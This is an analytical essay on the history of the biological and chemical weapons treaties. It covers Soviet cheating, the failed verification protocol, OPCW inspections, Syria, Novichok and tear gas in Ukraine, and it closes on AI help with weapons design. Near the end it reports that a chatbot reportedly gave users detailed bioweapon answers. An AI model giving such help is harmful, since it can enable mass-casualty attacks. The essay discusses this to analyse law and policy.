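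On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, promised to destroy the stocks and limited research to defence. He added toxins the following February, and asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return for either step. But he kept chemical weapons and renounced only their first use, because the military believed it needed them to deter Soviet ones. Both kinds of weapon carried a stigma, so the difference in treatment supports the view that he decided based on their military usefulness. Stigma may have influenced the timing, since a government criticised over Vietnam had reason to want a popular act of disarmament.

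### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain proposed in 1968 that the disarmament talks in Geneva deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and presented a draft treaty in July 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on banning both together until March 1971, when it suddenly agreed to separate them. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, which became the basis of the 1972 convention.

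The superpowers' text was weaker than Britain's. The British draft banned the use of biological weapons and any research aimed at producing them, and it had the UN secretary-general investigate complaints of use. The final treaty has none of these provisions, although its members declared in 1996 that its ban on possession also rules out use.

American officials knew they could not verify the treaty. They accepted it largely because they thought a cheater would gain little that nuclear weapons could not offset. In terms of the earlier inequality, they judged the temptation to cheat so small that a low chance of detection would be enough. But they based that judgment on their own needs, and Soviet leaders saw the temptation differently.

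### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, because it bans agents according to why they are held and not by a fixed list. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax, for example, but the same vials would be illegal if their owner meant to grow a weapon from them. A government that holds tonnes of anthrax with no medical reason for that much has also broken the treaty. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

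A rule of this kind still applies when someone creates a new pathogen. In CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, notes that many analysts think the treaty has kept covering the life sciences for five decades because it names no technologies. Delegates in 2025 wanted any new text to be "technology-agnostic" for the same reason. The weakness is that a government's purpose is hard to observe. Defensive research is lawful, so a government that tests how germs spread through the air can say it is studying how to protect people from them.

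Governments also disagree about what the treaty covers. In December 2025 Iran argued that biological advances with a significant chemical aspect belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention alone. Guthrie objects that someone could use the same logic to exclude such work from the chemical treaty, which would leave a very large loophole. His objection seems right, since much of modern biology is chemistry and both treaties already cover toxins.

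Article IV extends the ban to private people and companies by requiring each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the forbidden activities anywhere under its control. A government that ignores a private weapons laboratory is therefore itself in breach, which addresses part of the problem that the simple game between two states left out. But governments enforce this duty on themselves. As CBW Events points out, a country can host companies that contribute to a weapons programme without its authorities knowing, and some states lack the necessary laws or the money to apply them.

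A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The council may investigate, but its five permanent members can veto any investigation of themselves or their allies. Russia made the first formal complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States was running biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the inquiry Russia proposed, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten council members abstained. Western governments regarded the charge as wartime propaganda, but a true accusation against a permanent member would also have been hard to pursue through the Security Council.

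### The Soviet programme

The largest known violator, the Soviet Union, was a permanent member of the Security Council. It helped write the treaty, then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that some 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its height. Historians dispute some of his claims but accept that the programme was enormous.

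Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan they built a plant that could, by Alibek's account, produce 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war threatened. Much of the programme was standby capacity like this, so foreign spies had fewer large stockpiles to find. The civilian cover was easy to maintain because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much of the same equipment.

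Alibek said that he and many of his colleagues believed the Americans had a secret programme too, and they dismissed Nixon's renunciation as a trick. The treaty provided for no inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat and also left the United States with no routine way to reassure the Soviets that it was complying. Better evidence of American compliance might not have changed Soviet policy, though, because the careers and budgets of Soviet scientists and officers depended on their own programme.

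### True and false alarms

In April 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but outside experts disagreed about them for more than a decade, and Meselson was among those who found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to Sverdlovsk, where they mapped the victims' locations on the day of the accident and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

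In 1981 the United States made a second accusation, that the Soviet Union and its allies had attacked people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan with fungal toxins. Refugees from Laos described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined samples of the yellow spots, found that they were full of pollen, and concluded that they were bee droppings. The United States never withdrew the accusation, but most outside scientists remain unconvinced by it.

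So within about two years the United States made one accusation that was true and another that was probably false. Other governments had no access to the sites, so they had trouble telling which was which and tended to side with the superpower they already trusted. The problem of false alarms is particularly bad for biological weapons because disease outbreaks also occur naturally.

### How the programme came out

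Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme, which the treaty had no means of uncovering. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private rather than making a formal complaint. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that looked excessive for peaceful work, including a chamber for testing explosives, but their hosts denied everything. The experts left convinced that the programme existed, but without proof that would have settled the matter in public.

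Alibek joined a return visit to American sites that December and found them abandoned or converted to other work. He emigrated to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths and banned further work on biological weapons. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a system of mutual visits, which became known as the trilateral process.

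The visits began with non-military sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994. Russian inspectors then went to American and British sites, including facilities owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s before foreign inspectors had entered the main Russian ones. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security helps explain the failure, since each side wanted to see more than it was willing to show. Russia may also have still been hiding forbidden work. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

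The Soviet Union was the convention's worst violator, but South Africa, a member since 1975, also ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s.

### The protocol the United States rejected

After the Cold War, governments tried to add inspections to the treaty. In September 1993, a group of government experts reported on 21 possible measures and concluded that some would strengthen the convention. Negotiations on a binding protocol started in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman had produced a text of about 200 pages.

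The draft would have required states to declare their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine factories. A new organisation would have made a limited number of visits to check the declarations, and members could have demanded an investigation of a suspected violation. The visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations rather than to find every hidden laboratory.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft protocol or any revision of it. His main reasons were that it would not catch a determined cheat, would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk, and would weaken Western states' controls on exports of sensitive equipment. At the end of the year the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up.

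The first reason has some technical merit. CBW Events explains that germs reproduce and die, so inspectors cannot account for them as easily as they do for nuclear material. Even so, a cheater would have had to lie on a written declaration and then defend the lie to visitors. The American standard was also stricter than that of the 1987 missile treaty, which was agreed on the understanding that some violations might go unnoticed.

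A *New York Times* report in September 2001 supported the second reason. It revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts and copied a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said these projects were defensive and therefore legal. Critics thought the bomb broke the treaty's ban on delivery equipment, and the American government would certainly have objected if another country had built one in secret. Inspectors would either have exposed the work or forced the government to defend it.

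The United States was not the only obstacle. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who took part in the last stages of those talks and chairs the current ones, has said that members still disagreed on many fundamental issues in the text. Because the United States refused, the other members never had to reveal whether they would have accepted the text.

### The treaty's present resources

The treaty has 189 members. CBW Events reports that Kiribati became the latest in May 2025 and that only eight states remain outside. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) gives the same total in November 2026. The permanent secretariat in Geneva had three staff posts until the 2022 review conference added a fourth, and the treaty's annual budget is about two million dollars. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over that conference, has complained of "a complete imbalance"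 between the danger and the money states spend on it.

Members also promise to send yearly reports on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and defensive research. They agreed on this system of confidence-building measures in 1986. The number of reports rose from 106 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and reached 117 by 9 December 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row, but 72 members had sent nothing for 2025. Some small states blame a lack of staff. The reports help officials learn what is happening in their own countries, but nobody checks them, and most governments agree that they contain too little information to show whether a state is complying.

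### The talks of 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, putting verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group covers seven areas: help with peaceful uses of biology, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, aid to a state that has been attacked, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It is also designing two permanent bodies, one to arrange help for poorer members and one to review new science. Poorer states care most about the first and several richer states about the second, so neither is likely to be approved without the other.

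The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In December 2024 Russia stopped a plan for a special conference that would have adopted the two bodies. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group again failed to finish a year later. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation during that session. Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was using up the time to avoid blocking the result openly.

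Meyer tried to limit such tactics by rejecting any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto", he told the delegates. His practice saved time on individual paragraphs, but the final report still needs everyone's agreement.

At the start of the August 2026 session, delegations refused to confirm in the formal meeting several passages that they had accepted in private, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They made more progress in small groups, and by the end of the week members had agreed to 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they were, because all the agreements are provisional until members accept the whole report, and Meyer had set aside the hardest subjects, including sanctions and the role of consensus.

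One of the oldest disputes is about trade. Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries argue that Western export restrictions break this promise, while exporters want to decide for themselves which sales are safe. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes transfer controls as still deeply contested. The same dispute was behind one of the American objections in 2001.

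Five negotiating days remained after the August session. The UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the tenth session for 7–11 December 2026, so at the start of December the group had not yet held it or adopted a final report. The members' annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates already wonder in private whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, which would suit investigations of alleged use but does not cover secret development.

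Success in December would not create an inspectorate. The draft report proposes another working group to study verification, and delegates disagree about whether any of the group's recommendations could be legally binding. In December 2025, some delegates estimated that setting up a new organisation would take at least a decade, even if negotiations began immediately.

### The American proposal for AI verification

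President Trump proposed what sounded like a faster route in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025. He said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a striking change for a government that had rejected the protocol in 2001, but he did not explain how the system would work. Eleven months later, American delegates were among those who raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft report.

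Software could compare states' yearly reports with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite pictures, which is far more material than a staff of four could read. It could then flag a laboratory whose purchases did not match its declared work. But a mismatch would only be a reason to ask questions, and someone would still need the right to visit the laboratory and get answers. Under the general-purpose criterion, whether work is allowed often depends on why a scientist grew a culture, and satellite pictures cannot show that. Other governments would also want to know who trained the system and chose its data. Russia, for example, is unlikely to accept an accusation produced by American software.

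### Whether the norm survived

Biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and Guthrie, in CBW Events, gives the convention a major part of the credit, though it is often called weak. Paxton and Yassif, introducing the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cite a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. It found that 23 had or probably had a programme at some time, 3 only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. No government today openly claims a right to the weapons. When the Soviet programme came to light, other members stayed in the treaty, and the United States did not resume making biological weapons.

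The treaty may be getting some credit for decisions that governments had already made. Most of the 23 states had dropped their programmes by the time they joined, as the United States had under Nixon. A few may have done so in order to join, but the count does not separate them from those that had lost interest. It also misses any programme that nobody suspects. One essay in the same collection says there is evidence that several states have programmes now, though it does not name them.

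The harsher reading, that an unverified ban disarmed only the states that complied, is accurate for the superpowers in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States destroyed its stocks by 1973, and the Soviet Union spent most of the next two decades building up its own. But the Americans thought they could do without biological weapons, and their nuclear weapons still protected them. They lost much less than they would have by honouring a one-sided ban on missiles.

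The low usefulness of biological weapons kept honest states in the treaty, but it also weakened the threat against a cheater. In the simple game, fear that the other side will rearm deters cheating. The United States had no wish to rearm with biological weapons, so the Soviet Union would not have faced that punishment even if detection had been certain.

Stigma did not prevent the Soviet programme either, though it probably helps explain why Soviet leaders hid the work instead of withdrawing from the treaty, which Article XIII allowed with three months' notice. Secrecy may have limited the danger a little, because an army cannot easily train ordinary units to use a weapon it denies having. But thousands of scientists still made the weapons, many believing that the other side was doing the same.

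The two readings are compatible because they describe different governments. Most states have complied without inspections because they did not want biological weapons, while the Soviet Union, which wanted them most, violated the treaty for nearly two decades. The treaty is therefore safest while few governments see a use for such weapons, and a more controllable one, whether or not it was designed with AI, could lead more governments to want it.

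## A ban with inspection: the Chemical Weapons Convention

When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, he kept chemical ones because the Soviet Union had them. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required them to destroy all their chemical weapons while foreign inspectors watched. The Convention might show whether inspection helps states give up weapons they think they need, which the biological treaty can't.

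### How agreement became possible

The Geneva talks on chemical weapons went on for two decades after diplomats separated them from the talks on biological weapons. In the book *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006), Ralf Trapp, an official of the treaty's inspectorate, calls the talks of the 1970s exploratory. American and Soviet negotiators also tried and failed to agree between themselves on a ban on nerve agents alone. In the 1980s both countries kept developing new chemical weapons while they negotiated.

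Inspection was one of the hardest subjects to negotiate. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at short notice, and the Soviet Union refused. When Soviet leaders accepted the idea in 1987, Western governments began to worry about what foreign inspectors might see at their own secret sites, as the Americans had in the missile talks. Britain rehearsed inspections at its military bases to find out how much a host could cover up without making the visit pointless. The final treaty allows a host to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, a practice known as managed access.

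Meanwhile, Iraq's gas attacks had shown that a country outside the two Cold War alliances could build a chemical arsenal, largely with foreign equipment and ingredients. Trapp thinks fear of more such arsenals pushed negotiators towards a broad ban and flexible ways to investigate violations.

On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, with inspectors from each country checking the other. The accord never took effect, but before the worldwide treaty existed, it committed the two countries with the largest stocks to destroying most of them. The United States still wanted to keep 2 per cent of its weapons until every country able to make them had joined the treaty. It dropped that condition in May 1991, a few months after defeating Iraq without using gas.

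By then the Cold War was ending, and neither country had much reason to keep the rest. Trapp writes that negotiators settled some of the last disputes only in the final weeks, and they finished the text in September 1992. The Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections five years earlier, so the timing suggests that the weapons' falling usefulness mattered at least as much as inspection.

Trapp calls chemical companies firm supporters of the treaty, even though inspectors might learn their secret processes. The companies demanded protection for their trade and confidential information and worried about bad publicity. Company experts advised the negotiators, and some firms opened their plants for trial inspections. They also had something to gain, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that do not join. American drug companies never gave the biological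 protocol comparable support.

### Declarations, schedules and routine visits

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Each member must declare any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and the civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. The definition of a chemical weapon is unusually wide. It includes an empty shell designed for gas and a tank of ingredients that someone intends to turn into nerve agent.

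Like the biological convention, the treaty has a general-purpose criterion, so a poison can be illegal even if no official list mentions it. The lists, called schedules, instead determine which civilian plants governments must report and which ones inspectors may visit.

| Category | Examples | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams, for medical or research laboratories | Every declared site |
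| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

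On a routine visit to a factory, inspectors compare its equipment and records with what the government declared, and check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. The factory usually gets two to five days' notice. Plants in the last category are by far the most numerous, and some could switch to making weapons, but the OPCW's 2002 budget allotted them only 32 of 132 industry inspections. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, Britain welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections in the 2027 budget. Even at that rate, the OPCW will each year visit only a small fraction of the plants open to inspection.

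The schedules sometimes impede harmless work. Many countries use tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, in medical tests, and members had to amend the treaty so that hospitals and laboratories could get it without a long wait. The thresholds also leave a gap, because a medical or research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year need not declare them, even though a few milligrams of some nerve agents can kill.

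All this is expensive. The OPCW's budget for 2005 was nearly 76 million euros, many times what the biological treaty gets even now.

### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To reach hidden ones, the convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members. At least 31 members must therefore vote against the inspection, and abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting to let it proceed.

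The detailed rules are less demanding. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host may then wait up to another 108 hours before letting them inside the site. During that wait, they can watch for vehicles leaving. Under managed access, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can also limit sample tests to whether a listed chemical is present, much like the missile sensor of the 1980s. A host that restricts access must try to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

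Robert Mathews, an Australian scientist who helped draft the treaty, recalls in Thakur and Haru that some people in 1992 expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year, but there have been none. He points out that members have often used a milder procedure instead. Article IX lets a government ask another for an explanation, with the Executive Council's help if necessary, and call for a special conference if its doubts remain after 60 days.

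Governments have other reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser must explain its suspicions, which may reveal how its spies work. If the host uses the five days to remove evidence and inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the cheater gets a favourable report. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection, and some officials and analysts feared that the threat of inspection would lose credibility.

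*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after a chemical attack at Douma. The allies' targets included a research centre at Barzah that OPCW inspectors had visited the previous November without finding banned work. This may show that the allies bombed the wrong place, or that the inspectors had missed the evidence and would have missed it again. The Security Council had also already ordered Syria to give inspectors unusually wide access, and a challenge inspection would have added little to it.

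The law professor Masahiko Asada, in his chapter of the same book, argues that challenge inspections work mainly by deterring cheats. But after nearly three decades without a request, a government with a secret laboratory may reasonably expect never to face one. Even the United States qualified its support with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

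### The end of the declared stocks

The eight members that declared chemical weapons had until April 2007 to destroy them, with a possible extension to 2012. Albania missed its date by a few months, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. The United States and Russia, which owned nearly all the weapons, were much further behind. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) describes a suggestion by Donald Mahley, the American who had rejected the biological protocol, that members appoint a group to decide how to handle a missed deadline. In 2011 members let both countries continue past the deadline under closer reporting, with only Iran voting against.

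Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition on 7 July 2023 at a plant in Kentucky, and the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes in all. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts the declared American stock at nearly 30,000 tonnes and the Russian one at about 40,000. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

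No other disarmament treaty has eliminated so large an arsenal under international supervision, but how much the supervision contributed is harder to say. Mathews wrote in 2006 that such close monitoring no longer seemed necessary, because the American and Russian presidents had declared that neither country regarded the other as a threat. On that view, the two countries would have destroyed most of their weapons without supervision. His confidence about their relations did not last, but by then inspectors had recorded much of the destruction.

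The total covers only what governments admitted owning. Libya joined in 2004 and declared 23 tonnes of mustard agent and 3,300 empty bombs. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred more munitions that he had concealed.

### Syria

Syria hid far more. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the convention under American and Russian pressure, which averted Western air strikes. The government declared weapons at 26 locations. Within a year inspectors had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war, and the crew of an American ship had neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea.

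But the OPCW could never confirm that Syria had declared everything. Its inspectors found traces of nerve agents that did not match the government's account, and Syria kept revising its declaration. Attacks also continued. From 2014 the air force dropped chlorine, which inspectors could not confiscate because the country needed it to purify water. In 2017 the air force used sarin again.

Proving that an attack had happened was easier than getting an official body to name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation, which blamed Syria for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members, none of which can veto a decision, voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

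In 2020 the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks at Latamneh in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, another first, but nothing suggests that this persuaded Assad to give up any hidden bombs. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic and reports that Syria and Russia denied the findings.

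Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the new government arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the searches uncovered dozens of undeclared munitions. Karabacak and Demir (2026), in *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, report 54 aerial bombs like those used at Latamneh, 25 rockets or other ground-launched munitions like those used at Ghouta, and ingredients for sarin.

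The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July. Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and inspectors verified their destruction in August. The OPCW's director-general called this the first verified destruction of declared weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). The OPCW suspects about 100 sites beyond the original 26, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Russia reacted sceptically to the discovery and told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

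In both Libya and Syria, hidden weapons came to light only after the government that hid them had fallen. In Syria, inspectors had established years earlier that the official account was incomplete, which no one could do officially for the Soviet germ programme. But they still did not know where to look and could not force Assad to let them in.

### The Novichok poisonings

Russia poses a different problem, because it destroyed a huge declared stock under supervision. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that the destruction was complete. In March 2018 someone in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia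 denied involvement.

Trapp mentions that Soviet chemists were developing the Novichok agents while diplomats were still negotiating the convention, and that worry about secret new weapons was one reason it defined chemical weapons so broadly. The Novichok used in Salisbury was therefore illegal as a weapon even though none of the convention's schedules listed it. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the organisation did not say who had used it.

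In November 2019, members decided to add the Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules, which had never been expanded before. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal, and Russia, which denied having had a Novichok programme, made another. Members accepted both by consensus. A state that makes the listed agents now has to declare them, but this helps only if the state declares them honestly.

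The list was out of date within a year. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not among them. In October 2026 the British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* repeated Britain's accusation that Russia had poisoned Navalny with a Novichok in 2020. It added that Russia had "highly likely" killed him in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in some South American frogs. Russia denies poisoning him.

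An assassin needs so little poison that inspectors looking for industrial quantities would probably never notice its production. They can still provide a credible chemical analysis after a poisoning.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of breaking the convention's ban on using tear gas in battle. Tear gas seldom kills by itself, but it can make ordinary weapons deadlier. Russian forces have used it to drive soldiers out of trenches so that they could be shot, according to Western intelligence findings cited in Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent*.

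Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian military counted over 6,900 incidents and three deaths between February 2023 and February 2025. By the end of November 2026 the count had risen to 14,189 incidents, and 3,664 soldiers had sought treatment. These figures come from one side, and independent laboratories have tested samples from only a few of the incidents. Wasil and colleagues report that in 2024 the OPCW considered the evidence from both sides "insufficiently substantiated".

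The evidence has improved since then. On 17 November 2026 Ukraine gave the other members a national report on an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. A drone had dropped a grenade into a trench, and two OPCW-approved laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the scene. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that investigators traced the grenade to a Russian state-owned factory and found that such grenades pass through a military arsenal to units at the front. The OPCW's staff confirmed that the procedures met its standards. The laboratories identified the chemical, but it was Ukraine, a party to the war, that concluded Russian troops had used it.

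On 25 November, during the members' annual conference, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW identify those responsible. The OPCW team that identifies attackers in Syria has no general mandate to do so elsewhere.

Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of chemical attacks. RIA Novosti's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия* (2026) reports Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, on 6 January and 17 April 2026. Russia's envoy also claimed in March, according to TASS's *Ukraine's chemical weapon provocations, terrorism*, that Ukraine planned to stage chemical incidents and blame Russian troops. Russia's accusations need the same independent testing as Ukraine's, since a government's denial of its own attacks does not show that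 the other side is innocent.

The conference did impose a small political penalty on Russia. On 24 November, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026) gives the votes as 117 for Poland, 111 for Estonia and 46 for Russia. Russia is excluded from some decisions as a result, but it remains an OPCW member and is still fighting in Ukraine.

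### What the inspectors changed

The convention's clearest advantage over the biological convention is that it provides a way to establish facts. Other governments had little independent evidence about Sverdlovsk or yellow rain. The OPCW has trained inspectors and a network of laboratories, so a state that denies an attack has to explain away their results as well as its rival's accusation. Russia still disputes the OPCW's findings on Syria, but has to attack the organisation's honesty to do it.

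Inspection also let governments verify that others were destroying their declared weapons. This mattered more for chemical weapons than for biological ones, which the United States had been more willing to give up. The convention is harder to apply to private groups. Members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995. The European Union course *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* points out that the convention does not specifically address terrorism. However, it does require member states to criminalize chemical weapons in their own laws, and destroying the stockpiles left less for terrorists to steal.

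Detecting violations has done less to get them punished. Few governments would now answer a gas attack with gas, and most no longer have any. A treaty that disarms its members therefore also weakens the threat of retaliation that once discouraged cheating. Assad believed he was fighting for survival, and losing Syria's voting rights in The Hague was trivial by comparison. Russia can also veto any Security Council penalty against itself or its allies.

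Still, the violations since 2013 have been much smaller than the chemical warfare of the First World War or of Iraq's war with Iran. Apart from the sarin that Syria hid, they have mostly involved chlorine, tear gas and tiny amounts of poison for killing individuals. These are easy to obtain or conceal without the large, dedicated factories that inspectors are best at finding. Some of this restraint may be because chemical weapons have little military use. Russia, for example, has plenty of explosives it can use instead. But the pattern also suggests that inspection works much better against weapons that need hundreds of tonnes of material than against those that need a few grams.

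## Where the line could be drawn for AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Advice from an AI model is even harder for inspectors to detect than a few grams of nerve agent, but a weapon made with that advice is already illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both define what they ban by its purpose, so it makes no legal difference whether a chemist or a computer program designed the weapon. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have also agreed at several review conferences that Article I covers every relevant scientific development.

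Because both treaties also ban development, they arguably cover work on a computer. A defence ministry that uses a model to design a deadlier pathogen as a weapon would break the convention before anyone grew the pathogen. The same work could be lawful if the ministry wanted to prepare a vaccine. A treaty forbidding states to design such weapons with AI would therefore mostly repeat existing law. It is harder to say what the law should require of a company whose model helps somebody else design them.

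### Helping a stranger

The closest existing rule is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids a member state to assist "anyone" in making chemical weapons and requires it to impose the same prohibition on people and companies in its territory. The Biological Weapons Convention has a narrower rule on assistance, which only forbids a state to help other states or international organisations get the weapons. It also forbids a state to transfer the agents and equipment to anyone. A chatbot is not a biological agent or a device designed to spread one, and neither convention mentions software that gives advice.

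UN Security Council Resolution 1540 fills part of the gap. The council adopted it in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed a smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. It binds every UN member, including those outside the conventions. States must not support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must ban such groups from acquiring them and anyone from assisting or financing the attempt. They must also control related materials, which the resolution defines to include technology on national control lists. A government could therefore put a dangerous model on its list and require a licence to export it, without waiting for a new treaty. But each government decides whether to do this, and the committee that oversees the resolution cannot inspect or punish them.

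Suppose a public chatbot helps a stranger grow a pathogen for an attack. The stranger has committed a crime in any country that obeys the resolution, but the company probably hasn't. Helping with a crime is usually illegal only if done knowingly, and perhaps nobody at the company read the conversation.

Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* relays a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation in which users got detailed answers about biological weapons from OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to American law enforcement. At the time, no American law required AI companies to restrict or disclose such queries. Anthropic also acted voluntarily when it blocked several suspicious biology projects, as Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*.

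### The evidence on uplift

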